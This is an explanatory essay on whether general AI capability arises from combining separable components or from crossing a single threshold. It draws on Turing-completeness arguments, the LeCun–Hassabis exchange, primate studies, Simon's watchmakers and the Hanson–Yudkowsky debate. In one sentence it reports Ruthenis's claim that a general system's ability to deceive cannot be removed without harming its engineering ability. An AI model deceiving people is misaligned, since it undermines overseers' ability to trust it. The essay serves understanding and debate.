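# Does general AI capability come from combining separate components or from crossing a threshold?

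## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of mental work, though researchers disagree about the definition. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra, the model his company had just released. He conceded that it had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be amazed if the model matched every human cognitive ability.

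"Bits and pieces" is a claim about how general ability arises, and the debate over that question is much older than Astra. Some researchers hold that general intelligence is a set of abilities, such as planning and tool use, that engineers can build separately and then combine. Others see it as a single property that a system either has or lacks. Still others think it is only the number of different tasks a system can do.

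Public statements about AGI tend to mix these ideas. Earlier in 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted Brockman as putting himself "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, which treats it as an amount. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he expected some model of about this time to cross "most people's AGI threshold", which treats it as a line. The two statements are compatible, since one can be 70% of the way to a line. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar announcement. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, it is hard to know what either was claiming about the nature of AGI.

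### Four questions

At least four questions are tangled together here, and an answer to one settles less about the others than people tend to assume.

1. Are abilities separable? Planning, say, might appear, improve or break down in a system while its command of language stays as it was.
2. If they are separable, is it enough to combine them? A full set of abilities might still lack whatever makes them work as one mind.
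3. Is generality a matter of degree or of kind? Fluency in French comes in degrees. Holding a driving licence does not.
4. Does generality arrive suddenly? This is about timing only.

Separable parts can produce a result suddenly or gradually. A mechanic can replace a bicycle's frame, wheels, pedals or chain separately, but pedaling doesn't move the bicycle until the chain is on. In a restaurant kitchen, the menu grows gradually as each new cook brings a few more dishes.

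A result can appear suddenly even if no missing part was added. Suppose a job has ten steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and the failures are independent. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 90% of the time. Steady improvement in the steps would look like a leap to someone who counted only finished jobs.

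A single property can also develop gradually. Physical fitness is, roughly, one property that improves running, swimming and climbing together, and it takes months to build. A difference of kind need not have a first moment either. A tadpole turns into a frog, which breathes and moves differently, but nobody can name the minute when it happens. So even if Brockman is right that AGI came gradually, that is only weak support for the view that it consists of parts. The same goes for the "continuous ramp" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers to talk of in Information Age, since either separate parts or a single growing property could produce it.

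### Parts, breadth and two senses of threshold

A component is an ability, or the mechanism behind it, that a researcher treats as one part of a larger mind or system. Separability is the degree to which one component can appear, disappear, improve or be damaged without changing the others. Integration means that components work together to do tasks that none of them can do alone. For example, a pianist who sight-reads has to read notation and control ten fingers at the same time and at tempo, and many people can do only one of these.

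Three components often come up in arguments about AI. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by considering its consequences before acting, as when a traveller checks the time of the last train home before buying a concert ticket. Self-modelling is representing one's own states, knowledge, abilities or likely behaviour and using that representation, as when a student who knows she is weak at geometry revises it first. Tool use is using an outside resource to help solve a task, as a translator does with a dictionary or an AI system does with a search engine.

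Abilities with different names can overlap in practice. Someone who writes a shopping list because he knows he will forget the milk is modelling himself, planning ahead and using a tool at once. Having three names for these abilities does not show that three separate mechanisms produce them, in a person or a machine. Much of the evidence on separability comes from attempts to find out whether the mechanisms are separate.

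Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do at a stated standard. A handyman who can plumb, plaster and rewire a house has more breadth than a watchmaker, who may be far better at her one trade. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. How good a system is and how general it is are separate dimensions, and claims about AGI often confuse the two.

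"Threshold" has two senses. A mechanistic threshold is a point at which a new kind of internal process appears. For example, a child who has memorised the times tables up to ten may later grasp how multiplication works. Her marks on those tables stay the same, and the difference shows only when someone asks her for 13 times 14. A capability threshold is a point at which measured performance rises abruptly across many tasks. A short-sighted child who gets her first glasses can read the blackboard, catch a ball and recognise a friend across the street that same afternoon, though no new mental process has appeared. Either kind of threshold can occur without the other, so neither a jump in scores nor a smooth curve settles whether a new process has appeared.

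### Language models, training and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. The model predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. Musser notes that predicting well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices behind good attempts more likely. Franzen (2026) reports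 in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to the two methods together, with reinforcement learning meant to teach the model to connect information and carry out longer tasks.

Neither procedure requires anyone to design a planning part or a self-modelling part, though distinct parts may have formed inside the network during training. Engineers also deliberately add memory, search engines and control programs outside the network. The software around a model that supplies these is usually called its harness. The question about components therefore applies to both the network and its harness, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

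A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and reach the goal. Exams designed for people can mislead when given to machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that popular tests such as the bar exam do not distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score establishes strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. If she is right, anyone who thinks generality is a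 difference in kind needs a pattern across many scores or evidence of how the system works internally.

### Three positions

The assembly position is that generality consists of abilities that can exist separately, plus connections that let them work together. A careful defender accepts that the connections must also be built, but expects this to take only ordinary engineering. The most direct support comes from patients with brain damage, who, Musser writes, can lose the power to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different problems require different abilities. She adds that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, are poor long-term planners partly because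 they learn fast and flexibly. This supports the claim that abilities are separable but weakens the case for combining them, since two conflicting abilities may achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

On the threshold position, generality is a single property that makes the other abilities possible. Combining a chess program, a calculator and a spelling checker does not produce a system that can do a fourth thing, however good each of them is, whereas a system with the right property can take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the property came with language. He suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that any system that masters it gains a broader capacity, and that language models, unlike people, show no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning. On this account,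 AI has already crossed the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, made that case in 2023, when the models were far weaker. This is consistent with the threshold position because a system can be general and still be bad at most things. The position is therefore not a claim about human-level performance, though people often interpret it that way.

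The breadth position defines general capability without reference to an inner cause. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, as Scientific American recounts. The best argument for this is that tasks are the only thing in the dispute that anyone can count, and the only thing that matters to people who rely on the system. A machine that did everything a bookkeeper, a lawyer and an engineer do at a computer would still do all of it if we discovered that it runs on one mechanism, or on forty. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

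The positions differ in what one should expect to observe.

| Observation | Assembly | Threshold | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Scores move together mainly on tasks that share a component | Scores on very unlike tasks move together | Any pattern will do; only the number of tasks passed matters |
| Training curves | Abilities improve at different times, depending on the training | Many unlike abilities improve within a short stretch, or a new internal process appears and scores follow later | The count of tasks climbs, and no point on the way is special |
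| Damage to parts | One ability goes and the others stay | Damage to the core lowers everything | The count falls by however many tasks needed the part |
| Added parts | A new part helps wherever a task calls for it, if the connections work | Below the threshold a part helps only with its own job; above it, the system can put almost any part to use | A part counts in full if the whole system passes more tasks |

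The breadth column describes a deliberately weak view. It is closer to a proposal about what "general" should mean than to a theory of how minds work, and it is compatible with either of the others. A system that passed everything on a long and varied list but failed at simple things off the list would count against it. Walsh expects something like this. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

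The assembly and threshold views differ most clearly on what damage should do. If damage can remove language and leave reasoning intact, then those two abilities are not the same thing, even if their test scores used to rise together. Test scores and training curves are less decisive. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an Anthropic model that performs at expert level in some kinds of work and well below people in others. This looks like a collection of parts of uneven quality, but a defender of the threshold view can answer that generality was never supposed to guarantee skill. Steep training curves are also ambiguous, because steady improvement in the parts can produce a sharp rise on a task that requires ten steps to go right.

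Gains from adding a component to a model are easy to misread as evidence on this question. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes a test in which the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under a standard set-up that discarded its internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9% under one that let it keep that reasoning. An assembly theorist would credit the gain to memory, an added component. A threshold theorist would say that the model already had the ability to use the record, and that a weaker model would have gained much less. Two scores from one model can't settle this disagreement, which would require giving the same memory to several models of different strength and comparing the gains.

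However, Brockman told Stratechery that a number of the written "skills" his company had painstakingly put together over the year, to show its models the right way of doing things, now make Astra perform worse. This counts against the view that adding components increases capability. But it is one executive's remark, given without figures, and written instructions are more like a rule book than an ability.

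Judging the breadth of an assembled system also requires deciding what counts as one system. OpenAI said in September 2026 that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. AGI Society objects to crediting Astra with all of this, because abilities that several systems show together are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

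Several kinds of evidence bear on these predictions. Theoretical arguments for a single threshold and for assembly concern what is possible in principle. The empirical evidence consists of correlations between test scores in people and in AI models, attempts to score breadth directly, training experiments that test for sudden abilities and for combined skills, studies of damaged brains and of networks with parts removed, tests of models with added parts, and the record of frontier systems up to late 2026.

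## Theoretical arguments that generality is a single threshold

People who think generality is a single threshold usually start from Turing-completeness, an all-or-nothing property in computer science. A machine is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The mathematician Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936. A phone and a supercomputer are both Turing-complete, so the phone could compute anything the supercomputer can if it had enough time and memory.

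A general-purpose computer needs only one kind of instruction. In one such design, memory is a row of numbered boxes, each holding a whole number. The instruction subtracts the number in one box from the number in another and leaves the result in the second box. If the result is zero or less, the computer jumps to a stated line of the program; otherwise it goes on to the next line. The computer can add by subtracting twice. If box A holds 5, box B holds 3 and a spare box holds 0, subtracting A from the spare box leaves −5 there, and subtracting the spare box from B then leaves 3 − (−5) = 8 in B. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and the jump makes repetition possible. With enough boxes and patience, a programmer could write a chess program or a weather model using only this instruction.

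Without the jump, the machine can only work through a fixed list of subtractions once. However long the list, the machine can't multiply two numbers that someone puts in the boxes. Adding the jump is a small change to the design, but it turns a machine that can only add and subtract into one that can carry out any computation.

### From computers to minds

Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that general intelligence works the same way. The essay is mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but most of it depends on the claim that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. The argument has roughly four steps.

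1. Some important capabilities are all-or-nothing. Turing completeness proves that such things exist.
2. People can build a mental model of any mathematical object. When an object is too complicated to hold in mind, they compress it, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. A market follows different rules from a trader, and people can learn those rules too.
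3. Mathematics can describe everything in the world. So there is nothing that people could not, in principle, understand with enough pencil and paper. Their limits are limits of memory and speed.
4. A mind is always smaller than the world around it, so it has to rely on simplified models, and it cannot know in advance what kind of model it will need next. Any mind that copes everywhere therefore needs the ability in step 2.

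For the last step, he draws an analogy with probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning are enough to determine the rules of probability, so perhaps there is likewise only one way to be generally intelligent.

The physicist David Deutsch had reached a similar conclusion in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system becomes able to do everything in some domain. In one of his examples, Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks people made such a jump when they became able to create explanations, and that a mind that can explain even one thing can explain everything.

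Deutsch (2019) connects this to computers in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can. Only speed and memory could differ, and technology can equalise both. In a piece for the Oxford Martin School, he also uses universality to argue that AGI must be possible, since a computer can in principle imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. He rejects the assembly position, arguing that giving AI systems more and more predetermined functions will never produce generality.

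The numerals also show a gap in his case. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number, but writing a half also takes a decimal point or a fraction bar. A system is universal only over a particular domain. The domain of whole numbers is well defined, but nobody has defined the set of all possible explanations, so it is hard to say what being universal over it would mean.

### Universal and useless

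In a comment on Ruthenis's essay, one reader objected that Turing completeness is an extremely low bar and that there is no higher one. Engineers cleared it decades ago, and nearly everything useful since then has come from more memory and better programs. A one-instruction computer is universal as soon as it is built, but it does nothing until someone writes a program for it.

Speed matters just as much. Trying every possible program, shortest first, is a completely general way to find one for any task whose results can be checked, but it is too slow to be called intelligent. If the shortest program that works is 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ candidates of that length, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

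Ruthenis accepts that Turing completeness is not enough for general intelligence. He replies that general intelligence is a planning procedure that depends on Turing completeness and can immediately plan with any new concept the mind has built. If you forgot everything you knew about noughts and crosses, read the rules again and had an hour to think, you would probably win easily against an opponent that moved at random, because you could see from the rules alone that the centre is a good square. But an animal that finds a new fruit has to taste it to learn whether it is worth eating. The reader answers that animals also form abstractions, and that programmers have run planning programs on universal computers for decades without any great leap in results.

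Ruthenis thinks that planning is all-or-nothing because Turing completeness is. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an ability can come in degrees even if it requires something that a system either has or lacks. A planner could use most new concepts well, use others slowly and fail with the rest.

Running a program also differs from producing one, since a universal computer runs any program it is given, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation. A clerk with a rulebook and enough paper could do every calculation for an aircraft wing without knowing that it was a wing. So the pencil and paper in step 3 show that people can compute anything, but not that they can understand everything they compute. People also differ greatly in what they can understand. Many people who can explain why a cake sank never manage to follow general relativity. Deutsch could attribute that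 to time, memory or interest, but then what people understand would depend mostly on differences of degree.

Even a real threshold can depend on something that changes smoothly. Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. One idea then leads eventually to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 and above, it grows without limit. That is an exact threshold, and *r* can pass through it without any jump. But a system at 0.99 is already far more productive than one at 0.5, so it would be wrong to treat everything below the threshold as much the same. Limited time blurs the line further. Over the first twenty terms, an *r* of 0.99 gives about 18 ideas and an *r* of 1.01 gives about 22.

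This is only a toy model, and nobody knows whether intelligence has a quantity like *r*. Even if it does, and the threshold is exact, Ruthenis would still have to show that systems just below it are fundamentally inferior to systems just above it. The comparison with Turing machines does not establish this for any system with limited time and memory.

### A threshold that might not show

Ruthenis adds that the mechanistic threshold, when the core of general intelligence first forms, might come slightly before the capability threshold, when performance rises. A new core might have little computing power or rarely be used. Older habits might override it, and the wider system might be unable to direct it. He points out that *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before starting civilisation.

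Deutsch describes an even longer delay, of hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks early people could already create new ideas but that their societies trained them out of it as children. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he credits later progress to open societies, where people could criticise ideas and correct mistakes.

The caveat is reasonable, but it makes the view difficult to test, because a defender can always answer a smooth rise in scores by saying that the core is still developing. Impressive behaviour doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence either. Ruthenis discusses a language model that is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and correctly adds 3 to it. Although the model has almost certainly never seen this variable before, he attributes the answer to a ready-made procedure with an empty slot for the name, and suspects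 that language models do everything this way. He admits that a large enough stock of such procedures would be very hard to tell from a weak general intelligence. He thinks that asking the system to invent a new field of science would be a decisive test, but that only a strongly superhuman system would pass.

Still, some of his claims could turn out to be wrong. He says that nobody could remove a general system's ability to deceive and leave its engineering ability intact, because the two are the same ability. If engineers managed this, and the change lasted, that would be good evidence against him.

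He also says that a system without the core cannot do original science, and in 2023 he took the staleness of language models' ideas as a sign that the models lacked it. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, that observation is out of date, and someone who still held his view would have to say either that the core has formed or that original mathematics doesn't require it. The second answer would abandon much of the theory. Researchers could test the first by looking inside the network for one planning process that handles unfamiliar material of every kind. If they found only many specialised procedures, that would be strong evidence against the view.

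The reader asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no threshold. Ruthenis said that animals would succeed in ways that people couldn't make sense of, and that nature would be full of processes beyond human understanding. The reader replied that people couldn't understand most of nature at first, and that language changed this by letting them pool observations and build better models and instruments over many generations. Both accounts explain why people understand so much today, so that understanding isn't evidence for one over the other.

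Deutsch's view is harder to test, because he expects testing during the creation of an AGI to be counterproductive and thinks we will know one when we see it. But he predicted that programmers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers trained today's language models this way, so if any of them is general, he was wrong about how an AGI could be created.

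### Whether any mind is general

Some researchers reject the question because they think no mind is general. Gopnik's view, for example, is that different problems require different abilities. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

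Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also thought chess was a poor example, because people invented the game with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

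LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They say Magnus Carlsen, often called the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, limits on time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

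They are right that only a tiny fraction of possible problems can be learned without memorising every answer. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, a 309-digit number, to choose which settings light a lamp. For nearly all of these choices, no rule is shorter than a complete list of the settings, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the list.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose you see the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings, and any rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "always say 1", is right for exactly four of them. You can do better only if some strings are more common than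 others.

In the real world, though, some patterns are much more common than others. People need to learn about weather, illness, machinery and each other, which all have regularities that a learner can exploit, unlike a random wiring of ten switches, which nobody needs to learn. The theorem rules out a mind that is best at everything conceivable, but not one that can learn nearly anything with a pattern in it, which is closer to what Hassabis means. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each, but this treats the tasks as if they had nothing in common, whereas learning to read helps a child learn law, cookery and chemistry.

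Another of LeCun's arguments is harder to answer. In a talk at Columbia Engineering, he said that we can imagine only the problems we are able to imagine. If people had blind spots, they would not notice them. Ruthenis's point about animals is a partial reply, since people would at least notice an animal succeeding at something, even if they couldn't see how. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation, which some animals do well and people don't. But people worked out how bats do it, and built sonar. LeCun therefore has the better case about what people can do, while Hassabis and Deutsch have the better case about what people can understand.

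The two sides disagree less than their insults suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks that mattered in their evolution, and they would measure AI systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how many they can learn, both of which are matters of degree. Hassabis doesn't treat his kind of generality as sufficient for AGI. He had called the AI models of the time approximate Turing machines, yet at Davos in January 2026 he said that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. If both statements are true, those models fell short of AGI for some reason other than a lack of generality "in the Turing Machine sense".

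### Apes and people

The evidence for a threshold that most people find persuasive comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts. A modest change seems to have taken our ancestors across a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

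If a single general ability separated people from apes, one might expect people to be ahead at everything from an early age. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested something close to this prediction in a 2007 paper in *Science*. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else or following a person's gaze.

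| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (two and a half) | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but about twice as well on the social ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general advantage present from early childhood. It fits better with a specific talent for learning from other people, which would later improve their other abilities. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because humans tested both groups, so only the children were dealing with their own species. That could have exaggerated the social gap, but it does not explain why the children had no lead on the physical tasks.

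A defender of the threshold can reply that if the mechanism comes before the performance, a two-year-old might have the mechanism and not yet show it. Deutsch even predicts a social advantage, because he thinks creativity evolved when people needed it to copy each other's complicated behaviour, which requires guessing what the other person is trying to do. So the result counts against a threshold that improves everything at once, but not against one whose first use was imitation.

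Anatomists have not found an obvious new part in the human brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving the tissue into an even soup and counting the nuclei in a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would predict for a primate brain of its size. Gorillas and orangutans have roughly 30 billion. This is weak evidence for a difference of quantity, because cell counts reveal little about wiring, just as a count of the subtracting computer's boxes would be the same with or without the jump.

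Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, thinks the main difference lies outside the individual brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people do well because they inherit know-how accumulated over many generations, most of which no individual could reinvent. He cites the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The men tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The men did not prepare it that way, and Burke and Wills died. They had the same brains as the Yandruwandha, but the general ability those brains provide was not enough to work out the method in time. Ruthenis answers that a species can't have language and culture at all without the all-or-nothing property. Even if that is true, culture is evidence for the threshold only if one already accepts the theory.

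Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that even if there was a real jump between apes and people, it would not follow that AI will make one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, because these abilities made little difference to their survival. Chimpanzees were therefore bad at them, and a lot of easy improvement was available once they started to matter. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so there should be less easy improvement left to find suddenly.

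This reply works only for abilities that developers have been training. Ruthenis said in 2023 that developers were not yet training language models to pursue goals over long stretches, and he feared that the first attempt would release a large amount of unused capability. Since then, companies have made long tasks a central part of reinforcement learning, so the easy improvement he worried about has had several years to appear.

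## Theoretical arguments for assembly, and why parts may not fit together

The best-known argument for assembly applies to complicated things in general, including minds. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many of them are made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. Bodies, for example, are made of organs, organs of tissues, and tissues of cells. He answered that things with this structure are the ones that have time to form.

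### Two watchmakers and a safe

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make equally good watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on.

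Suppose each man has a 1% chance of getting a call whenever he adds a part. Hora must finish 111 units per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), and he completes about 90% of them on the first attempt. Tempus finishes about four watches per 100,000 attempts.

Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long, but he made a mistake in the last step. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a corrected calculation. If the chance of a call is *p*, adding one more part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before every try the watchmaker has to put all the earlier parts together again. The average number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts works out as

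*S*(*k*) = (1/(1 − *p*)ᵏ − 1) / *p*

When *p* is 0.01, assembling ten parts takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora needs about 1,174 steps for his 111 units. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps, so Hora is about 1,970 times as fast.

The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand parts, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Stable parts therefore matter most where interruptions easily destroy half-finished work. This is true of evolution, because an organism has to survive at every stage. It is much less true of training a neural network, because engineers save copies as they go and stopping doesn't undo the progress.

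Simon's other example fits training better. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who has to get all ten right at once would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, he can set them one at a time in about 500 tries. The clicks help because they let him see progress on one dial before the others are right.

The parts need not be completely independent. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak. Suppose a perfectly insulated building has thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures even out within each room in a few hours, but take days to even out between rooms. So you can predict a room's temperature for the next hour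 without knowing anything about the other rooms, and over a week you need only their average temperatures. If minds are like this, the visual system could process most of its input independently and exchange only summaries with the rest of the mind.

Simon thought that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rare. He qualified this for the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Saltzer adds that Simon's thesis is about which systems survive, so it doesn't imply that engineers should start with a hierarchy. They may have thousands of plausible ways to divide a system, most of them wrong, and a wrong division can rule out a function they later need.

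### What the parts might be

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the mind is made of many "agents", each too simple to have a mind of its own. In his example of a child building a tower, no single agent understands towers. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. The one that adds blocks relies on others that find, grasp and release them.

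Chains of command like this join some agents, and memory joins others. Minsky suggested that when a method works, the mind forms a "K-line", a connection to all the agents active at the time. Switching on the K-line later would restore something like the same state of mind.

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky argued that a mind needs more than a collection of agents. A five-year-old who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one will usually say that there is now more water, while an older child will say that the amount hasn't changed. Minsky suggested that the older child still has the agents that judge height and width, but has gained a manager that overrules them when they conflict. He named the idea Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from reorganising existing skills. Nobody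 has built a whole mind this way, so the book is better evidence that an assembled mind is conceivable than that human minds are assembled.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a more testable version of the question in 2008, and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that a few deep insights into the architecture of thinking separated the AI of the time from something far more powerful. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from content (accumulated facts, methods and skills) and from a very large number of small innovations. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about this disagreement, contrasts a single technology, such as a car, with a collection of technologies, such as a city, which has no single invention that makes it work. On Hanson's view, culture joins the pieces in humans by letting one person's discovery reach everyone else.

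*Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) gives several reasons to expect general capability to come from combining components. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Supposedly new AI architectures usually rearrange old ones. AI successes had mostly come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods on a larger scale. Recent successes had come from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Yudkowsky had pointed out that people good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Hanson replied that a shared resource, such as brain chemistry, could produce this correlation without any special architecture.

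He also accepted that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. A collection of parts can therefore have a threshold even if none of the parts is special. For example, a telephone network is nearly useless with three subscribers and useful with many, but no particular subscriber makes it worth joining.

People who later assessed the debate disagree about who did better overall, though some of the predictions are fairly easy to judge.

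| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | How it has turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right; language models have far overtaken it |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of scanned brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| How much computing power does a powerful AI need? | A great deal | Perhaps no more than a desktop computer | Hanson has been right so far |
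| Can AI projects easily share improvements? | Yes, once designs become standard | No, because designs differ too much | Mostly Hanson; one design, the transformer, dominates |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less, with the right architecture | Disputed |

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than work on uploading scanned brains. Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate its own practice. Language models can do a wider range of things than any other AI systems, and their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

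The evidence is mixed on whether ability comes from combining separate parts. Language models have a fairly simple, repetitive design, and Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson's view implied that something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should not exist. But language models also need enormous amounts of content and computing power, as Hanson's view would suggest. However, Hanson admired Cyc, whose builders entered its content by hand, fact by fact, whereas language models absorb content in bulk through one training procedure, without anyone having to divide it into pieces.

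In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described Comprehensive AI Services, in which general capability belongs to a large collection of services rather than to a single mind. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these jobs is to develop new services for tasks that no existing service can do. The collection can therefore learn to do almost anything without containing a general agent that pursues its own goals. Software interfaces connect the services, and people choose among the plans and designs the services produce.

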